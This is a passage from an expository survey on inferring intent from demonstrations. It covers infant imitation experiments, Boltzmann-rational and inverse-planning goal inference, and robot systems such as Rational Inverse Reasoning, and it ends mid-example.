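Infants can also ignore how an adult reached a goal when they can see what the goal was. In Carpenter, Call and Tomasello's *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually just put it in the house. When there was no house, they copied the hopping, presumably because they saw no other goal.

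Knowing the goal beforehand can help infants learn a difficult action too. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 70 infants aged 16 months, an age at which none had worked out how to fetch a distant toy with a rake lying to one side of it. Watching an adult do it made little difference. But if she first stretched out her hand towards the toy and said "I can't get it", infants used the rake on the toy significantly more often afterwards. There was no such effect in two control groups, one in which the toy moved by itself to attract attention and one in which the adult stretched her arm towards an empty spot. The infants apparently couldn't tell what the rake was for until they knew what she wanted.

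### Why did the infants use their heads?

In the most disputed experiment in this field, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 27 infants aged 14 months an adult switching on a lamp with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and use her hands to hold a blanket around herself. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) report in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* that, a week later, 69% of the first group tried the lamp with their own foreheads, compared with 21% of the second. All of the infants also used their hands.

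Gergely and his colleagues called this rational imitation. If an adult's hands are full, using her head is a sensible way to switch on a lamp, and an infant with free hands need not copy her. If her hands are free, she must have some reason for using her head. The reasoning is the same as with the wine and the juice. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the adult just wants the lamp on and that she wants to switch it on with her head, and suppose using her head takes 2 units more effort than using a hand. With β = 1, seeing her use her head when her hands are free raises the probability of the second goal to 89%. When her hands are occupied, it stays at 50%, because she had no other way to switch on the lamp.

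Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the infants were distracted by the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket and may not have taken in what she did with her head. The researchers first reproduced the original difference. They then had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute play session before she touched the lamp, and kick a ball instead of throwing it. This gave the infants time to get used to the blanket and see that she couldn't use her hands. If they were reasoning about her options, they should have rarely copied the head touch, but 11 out of 15 did.

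Beisert and colleagues also tried to create a distraction by leaving the adult's hands free and putting two red smiley faces on the table. Copying fell to 8 out of 15, but this was not significantly different from either original condition.

Heimann and colleagues then failed to find the original difference, first in a laboratory with infants about 16 months old and then in homes and day-care centres with infants about 13 months old. The table shows how many infants copied the head touch in each study.

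| Study | Hands free | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| A later replication that Heimann and colleagues cite | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 | |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | | 11 of 15 |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory, first 20 seconds | 4 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
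| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 7 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

The laboratory figures leave out one infant in the hands-free group who copied after the first 20 seconds. With that infant included, the rate was 50% in both groups. Across both studies, 46% of infants copied the head touch whether or not they could see the adult's hands. With 63 infants, a gap as wide as the original should have been easy to detect.

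Heimann and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may have arisen because the adult in their study never acted cold, so infants may not have understood why she was holding a blanket. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011) also left out the pretence of being cold and did find a difference.

Paulus and his colleagues, including Bekkering from the original team, proposed a third explanation, motor resonance, in which watching an action primes an infant to perform it if the infant could make the same movement. Infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so an adult who does the same is easier to copy than one wrapped in a blanket. As predicted, infants copied more often when the adult rested her hands on two balls on the table than when she held her hands in the air. In a later experiment, the lamp was placed so that infants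 could reach it without leaning on their hands, and the difference between the conditions disappeared.

Beisert and colleagues reply that the infants in their study copied an adult in a familiar blanket even though the adult's posture didn't match the infants' own. They add that an adult holding her hands up is distracting, so distraction would also explain the other results.

Supporters of rational imitation had replies too. In one of Paulus's conditions, a large button held the blanket closed, so the adult's hands were free underneath it. Infants should have copied her if the rational account was right, but they rarely did. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, point out that the infants couldn't see her hands and may not have known what a button does, so they could have thought her hands were busy. In another condition,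 the lamp never lit up and fewer infants copied the head touch. Buttelmann and Zmyj argue that this changed the adult's apparent goal from lighting the lamp to touching it, so the rational account made no clear prediction. Zmyj also co-wrote the distraction paper, published the same year.

The familiar blanket is still the hardest result for the rational account to explain, because it made the adult's limitation more obvious but had the opposite effect to the one the account predicts. However, the result comes from one group of 15 infants, and a larger repetition would be more useful than another theory. There is also some evidence that infants don't always copy an inefficient method that an adult chose freely. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence for an Inherited, Dedicated Imitation Mechanism*, infants of the same age saw an adult hit a cup with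 her elbow while her hands were free, but they hit it with their hands.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy in a way that looks much less intelligent. In Horner and Whiten's *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005), young wild-born chimpanzees from an African sanctuary and children aged 3 and 4 watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The person pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then into a hole in the front, which released the reward. The box was either opaque or transparent, and observers could see that the first step was useless only when the box was transparent.

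The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps with the opaque box, but mostly skipped the useless step with the transparent one. The children tended to copy both steps with either box. Psychologists call this copying of useless steps *over-imitation*. *The direct perception hypothesis* (Froese and Leavens, 2014) mentions a 3-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after seeing an adult twist it 16 times.

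*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) used a procedure similar to Meltzoff's and reports, roughly, that children imitate and chimpanzees emulate. But chimpanzees can also copy a sequence when they have no better information, as the opaque box experiment showed. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* questions the contrast more generally, because chimpanzees in later experiments copied the local habits of their group.

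One explanation for why children copy useless steps is that they believe the steps work. Children meet many objects whose workings they can't see, and an adult who deliberately does something to one of them probably has a reason. This would explain why children in one study kept copying even after the experimenters told them not to. But children can also pick out the useless steps and call them "silly", which is odd if they think the steps are necessary.

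Another explanation is that children are learning a norm, the proper way to do something. In evidence collected by Froese and Leavens, children explain their behaviour by saying things like "I had to do it how they showed me". They also protest when somebody else leaves out the useless step, even after seeing that the reward comes out anyway. Seeing this should correct a mistaken belief about how the box works, so their protests may instead reflect a belief about the right way to open it.

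A third possibility is that children copy for affiliation, to be like the demonstrator or to get on with them. In one experiment, 3-year-olds saw the box demonstration on a video that showed only the person's hands, and they tended to go for the reward without copying the useless step. This fits a social motive, though a video might just be less informative. According to Froese and Leavens, children don't over-imitate merely to please the demonstrator.

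Finally, children may copy everything first and work out later which steps matter, which is sensible when they understand little about the world. But 5-year-olds over-imitate more consistently than 3-year-olds, and on this explanation they should be getting better at leaving out unnecessary steps. Froese and Leavens similarly propose that people copy an action closely when they can't make sense of it, and they expect copying to decline as children become familiar with their culture. The same age difference seems to count against their view. Cognition and Culture's *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation* disputes their premise, arguing that puzzling actions don't make infants copy faithfully and can lead them to try their own variations.

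The protests make norms the most convincing of these explanations for older children, but they needn't all be copying for the same reason.

### Is over-imitation a failure to infer intent?

Over-imitation looks like evidence against intent inference only if the adult intended nothing beyond getting the reward. When the box is transparent, she can see that poking the stick into the top doesn't help her get it. If she deliberately does so anyway, the poking is probably part of what she means to do.

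The Boltzmann formula gives the same answer. Suppose using the front hole costs 1 unit of effort and using both holes costs 2, and an observer starts out equally unsure whether the person wants only the reward or wants to do both steps. With β = 1, a person who wants only the reward would use both holes 27% of the time. Seeing the person use both holes of a transparent box therefore raises the probability that she meant to do both steps from 50% to 79%. If the box is opaque and the observer assumes that both steps are necessary, the probability stays at 50%. So the transparent box gives better evidence that the person intended the extra step, even though copying that step looks more foolish there.

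On this view, the children have inferred a different intent, such as "open the box this way". This has some support, since according to Froese and Leavens, children treat an unnecessary action as a norm as long as the adult performs it intentionally. The adult's intention wouldn't matter to a child who copied blindly.

The chimpanzees' behavior is harder to interpret. They may not have inferred that the person meant to use the top hole, or they may have inferred it but had no desire to do the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only what the chimpanzees did with the box.

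### A model with three weights

Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, keep these two things apart. Their model, which is from the late 2000s, scores each available action in three ways and adds up the scores:

Q = λ_B × Q_B + λ_E × Q_E + λ_I × Q_I

Q_B is the learner's own preference, which favours saving energy, so doing nothing scores best. Q_E measures how well the action reproduces the final state of the demonstration, by any means. Q_I measures how well the action serves the goal the learner infers. The three weights (λ) add up to 1. A learner ignores the demonstration if all the weight is on Q_B, emulates if it is all on Q_E, and adopts the inferred intent if it is all on Q_I.

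The model infers the goal using a version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which has the same exponential formula as Boltzmann rationality, and picks the most probable goal. A goal can be a state, such as "the lamp is on", or can include a particular way of reaching that state, such as "the lamp is on because I touched it with my head".

The head touch shows how the parts combine. In this simplified version, the scores are invented and the weights are 0.2 for the learner's own preference, 0.4 for the result and 0.4 for the intent:

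| Learner's action | Own preference | Result | Intent (adult's hands free) | Intent (adult's hands occupied) | Total (free) | Total (occupied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Use a hand | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Use the head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the adult's hands were free, the learner copies the adult and uses its own head. If the adult's hands were occupied, the adult had no choice but to use the head, so the learner can't infer anything about the goal from that and uses a hand, which is easier.

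Lopes and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and reproduced the main pattern of results from three experiments: the toy mouse, the head touch and the two-hole box. For the box, the model matched the children's behaviour when inferred intent had a higher weight and the chimpanzees' when it had a lower one. With the opaque box, the model always used both holes, because it had no information that the front one was enough.

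Intent inference alone doesn't explain how infants responded to the toy mouse. Hopping is an inefficient way to get a mouse into a house, so a learner that relied only on inferred intent would conclude that the hopping was deliberate and copy it. Real infants usually ignored the hopping. The model matches their behavior only if it also gives some weight to the result. Either infants care about results for their own sake, or they don't expect other people to be so efficient.

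The model also predicts how a learner that gives no weight to the result will behave as its weight on intent gradually increases. The learner does nothing at first, then switches on the lamp with its hand, and finally uses its head. The middle stage looks like emulation even though the learner gives no weight to reproducing the result. Lopes and colleagues suggest testing this prediction by giving children a boring task and varying how engaging the demonstrator is.

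The model can't explain why children give so much weight to intent, since the researchers set the weights by hand. They also decided what each learner knew about the box, the lamp or the mouse. Fitting the head-touch results doesn't show that infants reason this way. The model reproduces the original pattern from inferences about the adult's options, but if Beisert and colleagues are right, infants produce it because they are looking at a blanket. The model doesn't include the effect of getting used to a blanket, so it would also get Beisert and colleagues' familiar-blanket result wrong.

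### Should a robot copy like a child?

The experiments give good evidence that children don't simply copy movements or results. By 18 months, they complete acts they have only seen someone try and fail to do, and at 3 or 4 they copy steps that contribute nothing to the result. How they do this is less certain, and in at least some of the experiments with failed attempts, children may rely more on what they know about objects than on understanding people.

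A robot could use the same shortcut. If it knows that loops go over prongs, it may be able to complete a failed demonstration with hardly any model of the demonstrator. But this works only when the objects suggest one obvious goal. The cracker box could go in storage or on the counter, and the robot couldn't tell from its knowledge of boxes whether the person cared where it went.

The experiments also don't show how much weight a robot should give to each source of information. Children have to learn the customs of the people they live with, so copying a pointless step may be worthwhile for them. A robot that unloads lorries has less use for customs, and could save time by skipping steps as the chimpanzees did. But when a nurse wipes a vial's rubber stopper with alcohol before drawing up a drug, the wipe makes no difference that a watching robot can see. A robot learning that job should copy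 the step anyway, as a child would.

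## How can a machine model the demonstrator's strategy as well as the result?

The nurse's wipe is informative because a nurse who only wanted to draw up the drug would have skipped it. To notice this, a robot has to predict what she would probably have done under each goal she might have had, and compare those predictions with what she did. It can make the predictions with a planner, the same kind of program it uses to choose its own actions.

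Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a general procedure:

1. List the goals the agent might have.
2. For each goal, work out what it would cost to reach it from every position, including positions off the best route.
3. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, calculate how probable the observed moves are under each goal.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, and repeat as the agent keeps moving.

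### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker and her colleagues asked whether people infer goals in this way. They told 16 participants that a moving dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places in a room 17 grid squares wide and nine high. Place A was in the top right corner and B in the bottom right, while the position of C varied. A wall rising from the bottom edge stood between the alien and the two corners. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

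When the wall was solid, an alien going round the top of it could have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two similarly likely. In other versions, a gap in the wall provided a shortcut to B. People who saw the alien ignore the gap and go round the wall rated B significantly less likely, although the alien's movements were the same.

A small calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose going round is 1 unit better than using the gap for an alien that wants A, and 1 unit worse for an alien that wants B. With β = 1, the first alien goes round 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. If A and B are the only candidates and are equally likely at first, seeing the alien go round raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%. When there is no gap, both aliens have to go round, so the probability stays at 50%.

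In a second experiment, 16 people watched a whole journey and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model allows | Goal during the journey | Goal at an earlier point | Route of a new journey |
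|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model uses almost no theory of planning. It treats whatever the alien has just moved towards as the alien's goal. In the first experiment it did almost as well as the best of the others, because all the models make similar predictions on most journeys. The correlation of 0.97 is therefore weaker evidence for inverse planning than it looks.

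Better evidence comes from the trials in which the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well but its earlier route fitted one better than the other. When the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The other three models predicted this difference, but the latest-move model predicted about equal ratings for A and B.

The third experiment separates the models most clearly. When the alien made a large detour, people inferred that it meant to stop somewhere on the way, and they grew more confident if it passed through the same spot from several starting points. A model with one fixed goal always predicted the direct route, so its predictions were unrelated to people's.

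No single model of goals did best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting β was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. So the experiments are good evidence that people take account of the routes an agent could have used, but they leave open which kinds of goal people consider, and when. They also measured how closely the models agreed with people, not whether the models were right about the agent.

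### Two plans for each goal

A planner can easily cover every square of a small room. A kitchen is much harder, because every arrangement of its objects counts as a separate state. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), found a way to manage with only two plans for each candidate goal, both of which an ordinary planner can produce. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions. The other is the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second, then

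P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Δ is large when the observed actions are an inefficient way to pursue a goal, so the goal predicts them poorly. If avoiding those actions would be less efficient, Δ is negative and the goal predicts them well.

In their main example, an agent crosses a grid with six possible goals. It is heading for E, but its route isn't the shortest to any of the six. The researchers' earlier method accepted a goal only if the observed actions could be part of an optimal plan for reaching it, so it would have rejected all six. The newer method ranks them. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes those steps has a length of 11.2, and the shortest that doesn't has a length of 8.1. For C, the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observed steps have a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C, so C is about 7.5 times as likely as A if the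 two were equally likely beforehand. By step 11, E is clearly the most likely goal.

Comparing the observed actions with the optimal plan overall loses information. Suppose an agent can move only up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Moving up is part of a shortest plan for all three, so this comparison can't distinguish them. But an agent that wants one of the side goals could have started sideways toward it without lengthening its route, while one that wants the middle goal would have wasted two moves by starting sideways. Taking this difference into account, with β = 1 and equal priors, gives the middle goal a probability of 47% and the side goals 27% each.

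The method is an approximation because it compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of 25%, but the formula gives 50%.

The accuracy of the inference also depends on how good the planner is. In one set of tests, Ramírez and Geffner showed their system half the actions of an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Each problem required 40 plans. With a planner guaranteed to find optimal plans, a problem took about 24 minutes on the computers of the time, and the true word was always among those rated most likely. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, a problem took 53 seconds, but the true word was among the most likely only 54% of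 the time. A third planner kept improving its plans for about four minutes and did as well as the slowest one.

Other researchers have since extended this approach, for example to agents that behave irrationally. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, reverse the connection and use goal recognition to improve planning. During a search, a planner has to choose which of many unfinished plans to extend. Their method treats each unfinished plan as somebody's observed behaviour, estimates how strongly it suggests an attempt at the goal, and extends the most promising. Two scoring rules of this kind improved planners that were already among the best. Faster planners should in turn reduce the computation needed to infer goals.

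### Candidate goals written as programs

Both of the older methods need somebody to supply a list of goals. That is easy when the goals are three corners or 20 words, but much harder for a household robot, which might be watching someone put away the fruit, the red things, or everything that needs to stay cold.

In Rational Inverse Reasoning (Zandonati and colleagues, first described in August 2025, since revised), a vision-language model proposes the goals as short Python programs. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns a task for the robot's planner. The task can contain goals, an order in which to achieve them, and limits to respect on the way. One program finds all the triangular blocks in a scene and returns the task of moving the largest to the top right, then the rest to the bottom left. It works for any number of triangles in any arrangement.

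The revised system learns from a demonstration as follows:

1. It reconstructs the scene in terms of objects, their shapes and their positions, and records how their relations change, such as when a mug comes to rest on a coaster.
2. The vision-language model writes several candidate programs. In the robot experiments it wrote five.
3. The system runs each program on the demonstration's starting scene to get a specific task. If the demonstrator didn't complete that task, the program scores zero.
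4. For each remaining program, the system works out which plan outlines fit what the demonstrator did. It also asks the planner for other outlines that would have completed the same task.
5. It samples many ways of carrying out each outline, with different grasps, placements and paths, and uses their costs to calculate how probable the demonstration is under that program.
6. The vision-language model receives the scores, with notes on what went wrong, and writes improved programs. High-scoring programs stay in the pool.

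After the last round, the system keeps the program with the highest score. In a new room, the robot runs that program on the scene and plans from scratch, so its movements may look nothing like the demonstrator's.

One of the robot tasks shows what the feedback contributes. An early program had the robot put utensils in a cup and then the other items in a bowl. It scored zero because the demonstrator had used the opposite order, and the feedback to the vision-language model identified which stage was out of order. Another early program had the right order and scored 0.08. A later version added a rule that the utensils should stand upright, and scored 0.12. The rule was correct, but the vision-language model's written reasons for adding it included the prospect of a higher score as well as common sense, so a flaw in the scoring could also steer its proposals.

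### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

A demonstrator can fall short of the ideal in two ways. She may choose a roundabout plan, or she may choose a good plan and carry it out clumsily. Zandonati and her colleagues' model would need a very low β to allow for clumsy movements if it had only one, and it would then also expect people to choose their plans almost at random. So it has two. One, β_plan, controls how reliably the demonstrator picks a good outline, and the other, β_traj, controls how closely her movements keep to the cheapest way of carrying it out:

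P(movements | outline) ∝ exp(−β_traj × cost of the movements)

P(outline | task) ∝ exp(−β_plan × F)

F is the cost of an outline as a whole. An obvious choice for F would be the cost of the cheapest way to carry the outline out. Zandonati and colleagues use a quantity called free energy instead, which takes account of all the sampled ways:

F = −(1 / β_traj) × log(average of exp(−β_traj × cost))

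Failed attempts count as zero in the average, so an outline gets a low F if there are many easy ways to carry it out and a high F if success depends on one lucky movement.

Suppose a mug stands behind a vase, and the system samples ten ways of carrying out each of two outlines. Reaching past the vase works once, at a cost of 1, and fails nine times. Moving the vase first works all ten times, at a cost of 2. With both βs at 1, F is 3.3 for reaching past the vase and 2 for moving it, so the model predicts that a person will move the vase 79% of the time. If it used only the lowest-cost attempt for each outline, it would predict that the person will reach past the vase 73% of the time.

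One reason to use free energy is that people tend to prefer plans that are hard to get wrong. Another is that the planner finds movements by random sampling, so a single unusually good one may be an accident of the search. A score based on the average is less sensitive to such accidents.

### Detours and upright mugs

Zandonati and her colleagues' system needs outlines that nobody demonstrated because a detour is stronger evidence of a subgoal when a more direct plan was available. In one of their examples, an agent can go straight to a goal region or pass through one of two other regions first. Suppose F is 2 for the direct outline and 5 for each detour. With β_plan = 1, an agent that only wants to reach the goal takes each detour about 5% of the time. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent means to visit a particular region, seeing it take that detour raises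 the probability to 96%. If something blocks the direct route, an agent that only wants to reach the goal takes each detour half the time, so seeing the same detour raises the probability only to 67%.

Comparing the effort required by different plans can't reveal every limit, because some limits take little or no extra effort to respect. Carrying a mug upright, for example, takes hardly any more effort than carrying it at an angle. If a person keeps an empty mug upright all the way to a coaster, this is informative because few low-effort movements would have kept it upright by chance.

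To compare how well possible tasks explain a demonstration, the system orders the tasks from least to most specific: put the mug down, put it on the coaster, and put it on the coaster while keeping it upright. It samples ways of doing the first task and checks what share of the efficient ones also do the second, then repeats this for the second and third. If one in ten efficient ways of putting the mug down leaves it on the coaster, and one in 20 of those keeps it upright, a demonstration that does both is 200 times as probable under the most specific task as under the least specific one.

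Going in steps makes the estimate more reliable. With these figures, a sample of 100 ways of putting the mug down would more likely than not include none that met both conditions. Sampling only from the strictest task wouldn't work either, because the planner would then keep the mug upright on purpose every time, which would hide how rarely this happens by accident.

This way of scoring can reward coincidences. If the mug happened to pass over a spoon, a program that required it to do so would score well. Zandonati and colleagues use prior probabilities to address this. A vision-language model is unlikely to generate a rule about passing over spoons, and the system can also penalise long programs. More demonstrations also help, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen three times.

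### Does scoring the plans help?

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 tasks in a simulated 2D world, where an agent moves coloured shapes around a table. In 25 of the tasks, the difficulty lay mainly in working out which objects had to go where. The other ten also involved more complex rules. In one, for example, the agent had to move either the circles or the boxes, depending on whether a triangle was present. The baseline used the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same description of the scene and the same outlines extracted from the demonstrations. It could revise its programs but got no scores from the planner. The table shows how often each version did the right thing in new scenes.

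| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% | 11.7 |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% | 36.4 |
| Spatial with more complex rules | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% | 9.5 |

Extra demonstrations made little difference to the baseline but nearly doubled the full system's success on the spatial tasks. We would expect this if the scores help the system use evidence it already has, since scoring programs against each extra demonstration can help rule out those that fitted the first by luck.

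The tasks were hard for people as well. The researchers asked 24 volunteers to write down what they thought each task was, and excluded one who had misunderstood the survey. The system correctly identified more tasks after three demonstrations than people did after one. Given the same number of demonstrations, it matched people only when it got credit if any of its five best programs was correct, while each person gave only one explanation.

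The researchers then tested the system on a Franka FR3 robot arm with four longer tasks: sorting blocks into bowls of the same colour, putting away fruit and utensils, tidying utensils and cans, and stacking blocks in rainbow order. A person gave each demonstration by controlling the arm through a virtual-reality headset for two to four minutes. The system then had to handle new objects in new layouts with added clutter.

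It found a program equivalent to the intended task 75% of the time after either one or three demonstrations. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Zandonati and colleagues report these as gains of 34 and 28 percentage points over methods in which a vision-language model plans without the scoring.

The 75% success rate comes from 12 trials on four tasks, and the system succeeded on the same three tasks each time, so the evidence is closer to three successes out of four than nine out of 12. The success rates also come from testing plans in reconstructions of real scenes. When the arm carried out the plans, it sometimes missed or dropped an object, and it had no way to notice and recover.

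The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the system, are more informative. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations fell from 57% to 10%. This 47-point drop is larger than the reported gain of 28 points, which was presumably measured against a stronger alternative. One version without the scores did better when the researchers also removed the detailed scene description from the vision-language model's instructions. They suspect that, without the scores as a check, the model had been writing programs that fitted the details of one scene too closely. None of the weaker versions found a program equivalent to the intended task. They succeeded in some scenes only because a program that was too simple happened to give the right result.

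This is close to a direct test of whether a model of strategy helps, since the vision-language model was the same with and without the scores. But the scores also include a check that the demonstrator completed the proposed task in the proposed order, which requires no assumptions about how people choose plans. The wrong order in the utensils example failed that check before any plans were compared. Removing only the comparisons and keeping the check would show how much of the gain comes from modelling strategy.

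Even the full system often failed in crowded scenes after finding the right program, because the planner couldn't find a way to carry it out. A better account of the demonstrator's intent wouldn't fix this.

### Recognising intentions without a planner

Some newer systems don't use a planner. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained one video-language model to suggest possible goals for a person in a video, and another to choose the most plausible of the top five. These steps resemble the proposing and scoring in Rational Inverse Reasoning, but the second model learns from labelled examples how to choose, and doesn't calculate what the person would have done with a different goal.

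The second model correctly answered 85% of the test questions in IntentQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about why people in videos do what they do. Humans got 78% right, and the best earlier system got 58%. Such results suggest that a large network can learn a lot about how people act without an explicit model of planning.

However, the benchmark makes the test easier by supplying five answers, one of them correct, so a model doesn't have to do the hard work of coming up with candidates. A language model that never saw the videos got 52% right, where guessing would get 20%, which means that many of the questions can be answered without the videos.

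When Rahimi and colleagues removed the options and used both stages together, the results were much weaker. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct ones. On the test questions, the two-stage system scored 19.2, while an off-the-shelf model with no training on the task scored 19.8. The two-stage system scored about five points higher than models trained to answer directly. Shared words are a crude measure, since "make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" have none in common, but the off-the-shelf model also scored higher on a measure of similar meaning.

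Rahimi and colleagues' system also assumes that the person isn't deceiving anyone or attempting anything impossible, so that a goal and an intention are the same. Recognising an intention then mostly means recognising a familiar activity. But a model of strategy is most needed when two intentions produce the same familiar activity, as with the cracker box that might only have been in the way.

### What the planner has to know

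An observer that uses a planner can recognise only what the planner can represent. The version of Rational Inverse Reasoning that Zandonati and colleagues tested had actions for picking things up, moving them and putting them down. It could not infer that a nurse meant to wipe a vial until someone added a wiping action. Ramírez and Geffner assume that every action has a predictable effect, and that the agent and the observer both know the exact starting state. In Baker and colleagues' models, too, the alien knows the whole layout of the room.

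The planner's costs also need to reflect what people care about. In the 2D tests, the cost of a plan depended on how far the agent moved and how many times it grasped something. On the real robot, it was an estimate of how far the hand travelled and turned. These measures leave out other things that matter to people. Zandonati and colleagues consider a person who could put a mug straight down on a distant coaster or pull the coaster closer first. By distance alone, the direct placement is the more rational plan, so pulling the coaster closer looks like a deliberate extra step. If the cost included the risk of a spill, pulling it closer might be the sensible way to do the same task.

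Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the candidate goals, so if the true goal is missing from the list, a wrong one can still look almost certain. A vision-language model makes a much longer list possible, but scoring can't select a program the model never wrote. In the 2D tests, one round of scoring and revision was often enough for simple tasks, while tasks with more complex rules needed several rounds to find the right structure.

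These methods all take computing time. Baker and colleagues' method has to plan from every position for every goal, which is practical only in small worlds. Ramírez and Geffner's needs two plans per goal. In every round, Rational Inverse Reasoning needs many sampled executions for each outline under each program, for each demonstration. This is feasible only because a graphics processor can generate the samples in large batches and the system can reuse them when two programs lead to the same task. The system must also reconstruct each scene first, which takes about 33 seconds on a powerful workstation. Behaviour cloning needs none of these computations when it learns, but it needs far more demonstrations.

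To save time, Zandonati and colleagues also have their system give zero probability to any task that the demonstrator didn't complete. This matters a great deal for reading intent. The system can still infer that a mug belonged on the coaster if someone puts it down in the wrong place and then moves it there, but not if they hold it over the coaster and then put it somewhere else. It would also rule out that the dinner guest with the broken cork had been trying to open the wine.

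## How can intent be read from a demonstrator who plans badly, fails or holds false beliefs?

A learner can infer that the dinner guest wanted wine only if its model of people allows for failures such as a broken cork. The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, but real mistakes tend to follow patterns. For example, people go to closed shops they mistakenly think are open, give in to the same temptations repeatedly, and fail to plan two steps ahead.

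Suppose a woman leaves her office for lunch, walks past a sandwich bar to a café, finds the café closed, and goes back to buy a sandwich. A learner that sees only the outcome infers that she wanted a sandwich. A learner that sees the whole walk but assumes she knew the café was closed treats the detour as noise, because it would have been pointless whichever place she preferred.

Now suppose the learner puts the chance that she didn't know at 50%. Assume that walking to the café is 3 units better than stopping at the sandwich bar for someone who wants the café and believes it is open, and 3 units worse for anyone else. With β = 1, the first kind of person walks to the café 95% of the time and everyone else 5%. The detour therefore has a probability of 50% if she prefers the café and 5% if she prefers sandwiches. If both preferences were equally likely before the detour, the probability that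 she prefers the café is 91% afterwards.

More data usually corrects for random errors, but it can make systematic ones more misleading. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose instead that he smokes on seven days out of ten. A learner with β = 1 assumes that whichever option he prefers is 1 unit better, so each day he smokes multiplies the odds that he prefers smoking by 2.7, and each day he abstains divides them by 2.7. The odds reach 55 to 1 after ten days and about 3,000 to 1 after 20. The learner predicts his behaviour well, but it is wrong about his preference because he wants to quit.

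### Planning a few steps at a time

People make systematic errors partly because planning is hard. They rarely work out a whole plan before they start. Instead, they think a few steps ahead, act, and think again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans this way.

The agent searches for a plan, but it may give up after considering any step, so the length of the search varies. In the main tests it considered 38 situations on average. It then follows its partial plan towards the most promising situation it found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search itself is also slightly random:

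P(consider a situation next) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost still to go) / γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how random the search is. The formula looks like Boltzmann rationality, but here the randomness affects which plans the agent thinks of. Once it has a plan, it sticks to it. Its estimate of the effort needed to reach the goal can also be naive. For example, it might use the distance to the goal and ignore locked doors, which makes the agent short-sighted in a recognisably human way.

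The observer keeps many guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, guesses that predicted the move gain weight. If a guess's plan has run out, the observer extends it by running the same short-sighted planner from that point. It regularly drops poor guesses and copies good ones, and sometimes tries a different goal or replans from the moment a guess went wrong. A goal's probability is the share of total weight held by guesses that include it.

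Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues tested this in a maze with a red, a yellow and a blue gem, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then is gone. In one run, the agent makes a mistake that it can't undo:

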